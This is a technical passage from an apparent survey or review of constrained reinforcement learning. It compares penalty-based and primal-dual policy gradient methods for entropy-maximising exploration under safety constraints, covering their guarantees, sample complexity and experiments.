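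Each step of PGP collects a batch of B runs, estimates d from the batch, computes the pseudo-reward and takes one gradient step. The pseudo-reward contains the product of the violation and the constraint's gradient, and the algorithm estimates both from the same runs that it uses for the policy gradient, so the errors are correlated and the gradient estimate is biased. A policy exactly on the constraint boundary has zero violation, but its estimated violation is positive about half the time and otherwise cut off at zero, so the penalty pushes the policy inwards on average. Wolf and colleagues bound the bias by a constant times 1/√B, plus a term of order Hγ^H from cutting runs off at length H. Earlier penalty methods for noisy problems often needed separate samples for the violation and its gradient.

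### The guarantee for the final policy

PGP's main theorem applies to the last policy rather than an average of policies. In a finite process, that policy's entropy is within ε of the constrained optimum in expectation, and the expected positive part of its constraint violation is at most ε. The theorem assumes strong duality, the conditions on the map from θ to d, and smooth functions. Entropy qualifies as smooth after the usual smoothing.

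The proof first shows that gradient steps bring the penalised objective within some ε̃ of the best constrained value p*. Writing v for the final policy's violation, this means that p* − f + βv² ≤ ε̃. By strong duality, f exceeds p* by at most μ*v. Adding the two inequalities gives βv² ≤ ε̃ + μ*v, and solving for v gives

v ≤ (μ* + √(μ*² + 4βε̃)) / (2β).

Reducing v to ε requires β of order 1/ε and ε̃ of order ε. A larger β makes the objective more sharply curved, so the steps must be smaller and the batches larger. PGP needs about β/ε̃ steps with about β²/ε̃² runs each. This gives about 1/ε² steps with 1/ε⁴ runs each, or 1/ε⁶ runs in total. For ε = 0.1, that is a million runs before constant factors, compared with 10,000 for VR-PDPG. Wolf and colleagues consider the batch size conservative and expect variance reduction to lower it, but have not proved this.

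Their formula for the penalty weight is β = (μ* + 1)(μ* + √(μ*² + 2))/ε. For the patrol, this is about 6.2/ε, eleven times the weight needed to reduce the leftover violation alone to about ε. Using the formula requires μ*, which a designer doesn't know in advance.

The rate also depends on how random the optimal policy is. Wolf and colleagues state the same 1/ε⁶ rate for an anchored softmax even if the optimal policy is deterministic. R then has to grow as ε shrinks, which makes their bound on κ grow like 1/ε² when there are three or more actions. The stated rate doesn't include this growth. This shouldn't matter for their own problem, because the slope of entropy is infinite where a frequency is zero. If the constraint is smooth and has a finite multiplier, every state-action pair therefore has a positive frequency at the optimum, and a fixed R is enough.

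### Experiments with PGP and PDPG

Wolf and colleagues compared the two methods on maximum-entropy exploration with a linear safety constraint. They trained each method ten times on the FrozenLake grid world and five times on SafeCartpole, in which a cart swings up a pole while staying within a limited stretch of track. They checked the policy at each of the last 1,000 training epochs for the grid and the last 500 for the cart.

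| Share of late policies that meet the criterion | PGP | PDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, violation at most 0.1 | 97.21% | 65.33% |
| Grid world, violation at most 0.01 | 92.43% | 51.01% |
| SafeCartpole, violation at most 0.1 | 96.89% | 70.03% |
| SafeCartpole, violation at most 0.01 | 94.49% | 53.33% |
| SafeCartpole, swing-up lasts over 60 steps | 86.11% | 41.64% |

PDPG's policies oscillated around the constraint. A rate near 50% at the tighter tolerance is to be expected when a method satisfies the constraint on average but not with every policy. PGP also kept the pole up more often, so its advantage on the cart did not come from excess caution.

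The size of the difference is uncertain. Wolf and colleagues searched for good PDPG settings themselves, and researchers have less reason to perfect a rival method than their own. The percentages cover thousands of checkpoints but few independent runs, and on the cart, one bad run out of five can move a figure by 20 points. The test also measures a property that PGP's theorem guarantees and PDPG's does not, though this is reasonable if the designer will deploy the last policy. Both constraints in the table are linear, so the figures don't show how either method handles a curved constraint.

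The penalty weight was easy to set on the grid because, once the policy was feasible, the final entropy hardly changed across several orders of magnitude of the weight. A larger weight mainly slowed training, with convergence taking about 5,000 epochs at β = 1 and 10,000 at β = 100. On the cart, average final entropies ranged from 787 to 826 for weights between 10 and 200, but the standard deviations were above 200, so five runs are too few to tell whether the weight matters there.

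A third task, PointMass, has a nonlinear constraint. A standard algorithm first trained a reference policy to move a point to the centre of a plane. PGP then maximised entropy under a cap on the KL divergence from the reference policy's occupancy measure. With a tight cap the point stayed mostly near the centre, and with looser caps it covered the plane more and more evenly. This is the expected trade-off, but the comparison with PDPG didn't include this task.

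SafeCartpole and PointMass have continuous states and actions, so PGP's theorem does not apply to either of them.

### Constraints without slack

PDPG needs a policy that satisfies the constraints with slack, and PGP's guarantee needs a finite multiplier. Fatkhullin, He and colleagues (2025) drop both requirements in *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity*. They study problems that become convex under an unknown invertible change of variables, such as policy optimisation.

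The first method replaces the problem with a series of easier ones. Each subproblem shifts the constraint slightly and adds a quadratic term, which makes the subproblem strongly convex and keeps the next point close to the current one. The hard part is showing that every subproblem has a strictly feasible point even if the original problem has none. The proof constructs one by moving a short way towards the optimum in the hidden convex variables. Running the algorithm does not require knowing those variables.

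For smooth problems, this takes about 1/ε² evaluations of gradients and function values, or 1/(θ₀ε) if the original problem has slack θ₀. For nonsmooth problems, it takes about 1/ε³. A second method, which also shifts the constraints, approximates the functions by linear ones and needs only about 1/ε evaluations if the optimal value is known. If it isn't, searching for it again requires strong duality, and the number of evaluations grows with the multiplier. All these guarantees apply to the last iterate.

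The patrol with an entropy floor of ln 3 has no slack and no finite multiplier, so neither PDPG's theorem nor PGP's applies. A quadratic penalty still works in the limit as β grows, but the violation falls like β^(−2/3) instead of 1/β and is about 0.014 nats at β = 100. The first method of Fatkhullin and colleagues keeps its usual rate on such problems if their other assumptions hold.

The counts are for exact evaluations, so they cannot be compared with the numbers of runs above. In reinforcement learning, each evaluation would require many runs, and the analysis would have to account for the resulting noise. The experiments cover a least-squares problem and a geometric program, with no learning agent.

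### Estimating visit frequencies in large spaces

The pseudo-reward for entropy is −ln d(s, a), up to a constant. In a continuous space the agent almost never visits the same pair twice, so visit counts are not a useful measure of how common a region is. Barakat, Fatkhullin and He extended policy gradients for general utilities to large state and action spaces in 2023. In later work, Barakat and colleagues estimate the occupancy measure by maximum likelihood, choosing the density from a given family that makes the observed visits most probable. Wolf and colleagues use that estimator for their continuous tasks.

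The result depends on whether the family contains anything close to the true d. Suppose a robot spends half its time at each end of a 10-metre corridor, and the designer fits a normal distribution to its position. The best fit has its mean in the middle and a standard deviation of 5 metres. Its density is about 1.65 times as high in the middle, where the robot never goes, as at the ends. The pseudo-reward is then 0.5 higher at the ends, so a method meant to spread the robot out rewards it for staying there. A mixture of two normal distributions would fix this case, but the designer would first have to notice the problem.

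A linear cap can be checked without a density estimate, because the agent can average the cost over its runs. In SafeCartpole, a poor density estimate would therefore distort exploration but need not hide a violation of the track limit. A KL cap, as in PointMass, is computed from the estimated density, so a poor estimate could make an infeasible policy appear feasible.

The variational form may avoid density estimation because it requires only expected rewards. In a continuous space, though, the vector z becomes a function of position and action, which the algorithm has to approximate instead.

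### Choosing between a multiplier and a penalty

| | PDPG | VR-PDPG | PGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee covers | Average over all policies, signed violation | The same, in expectation | Last policy, positive violation, in expectation |
| Gradient steps for error ε | 1/ε³, or 1/ε² if f is strongly concave | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |
| Sampled runs for error ε | Exact gradients assumed | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁶ |
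| Assumption on the constraint | Known slack | Known slack | Finite multiplier |

Fatkhullin and colleagues object that neither averaging the parameters nor sampling from the iterates gives an approximately optimal point in general. The objection is right about averaging network weights but less convincing about sampling. If a designer picks a training step at random in advance and keeps the network from that step, the occupancy measure averaged over the random choice satisfies a convex constraint as closely as the theorem guarantees. The network that is kept may still violate the constraint badly, which is the stronger reason to want a guarantee for the last policy.

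PGP's guarantee holds in expectation over the randomness of training, so a single training run can end with a policy whose violation is well above ε. Markov's inequality gives only an upper bound of 10% on the probability of a violation of 10ε or more.

Methods that use multipliers need not oscillate. Ding and colleagues attribute the constraint violations of Lagrangian methods, and their sensitivity to settings, to oscillation. They develop primal-dual methods whose last policy converges when the constraints are linear. The damped method of Müller and colleagues also addresses oscillation. Comparing PGP with such methods would be more informative than comparing it with plain PDPG.

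A designer can also combine the two approaches. At the end of a penalised run, 2β times the remaining violation estimates the multiplier. The classical augmented Lagrangian method adds this estimate to the objective as a fixed weight on the constraint, then runs the penalised problem again with the same β. In the patrol with β = 10, the first run leaves a violation of 0.046 nats, so the estimated multiplier is 0.92. The second run reduces the violation to about 0.008, whereas a penalty alone would need β near 70 to reach that level. Wolf and colleagues relate their analysis to this family of methods, but their theorem for sampled runs covers only the plain penalty.

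For a first attempt with a neural policy, the penalty is probably the better choice. It has only one weight to set, setting that weight too high mostly just slows training, and the final policy is the one the designer wants. A multiplier makes more sense when runs take a lot of time or resources, or when even a small remaining violation matters and the designer is able to damp the oscillation.
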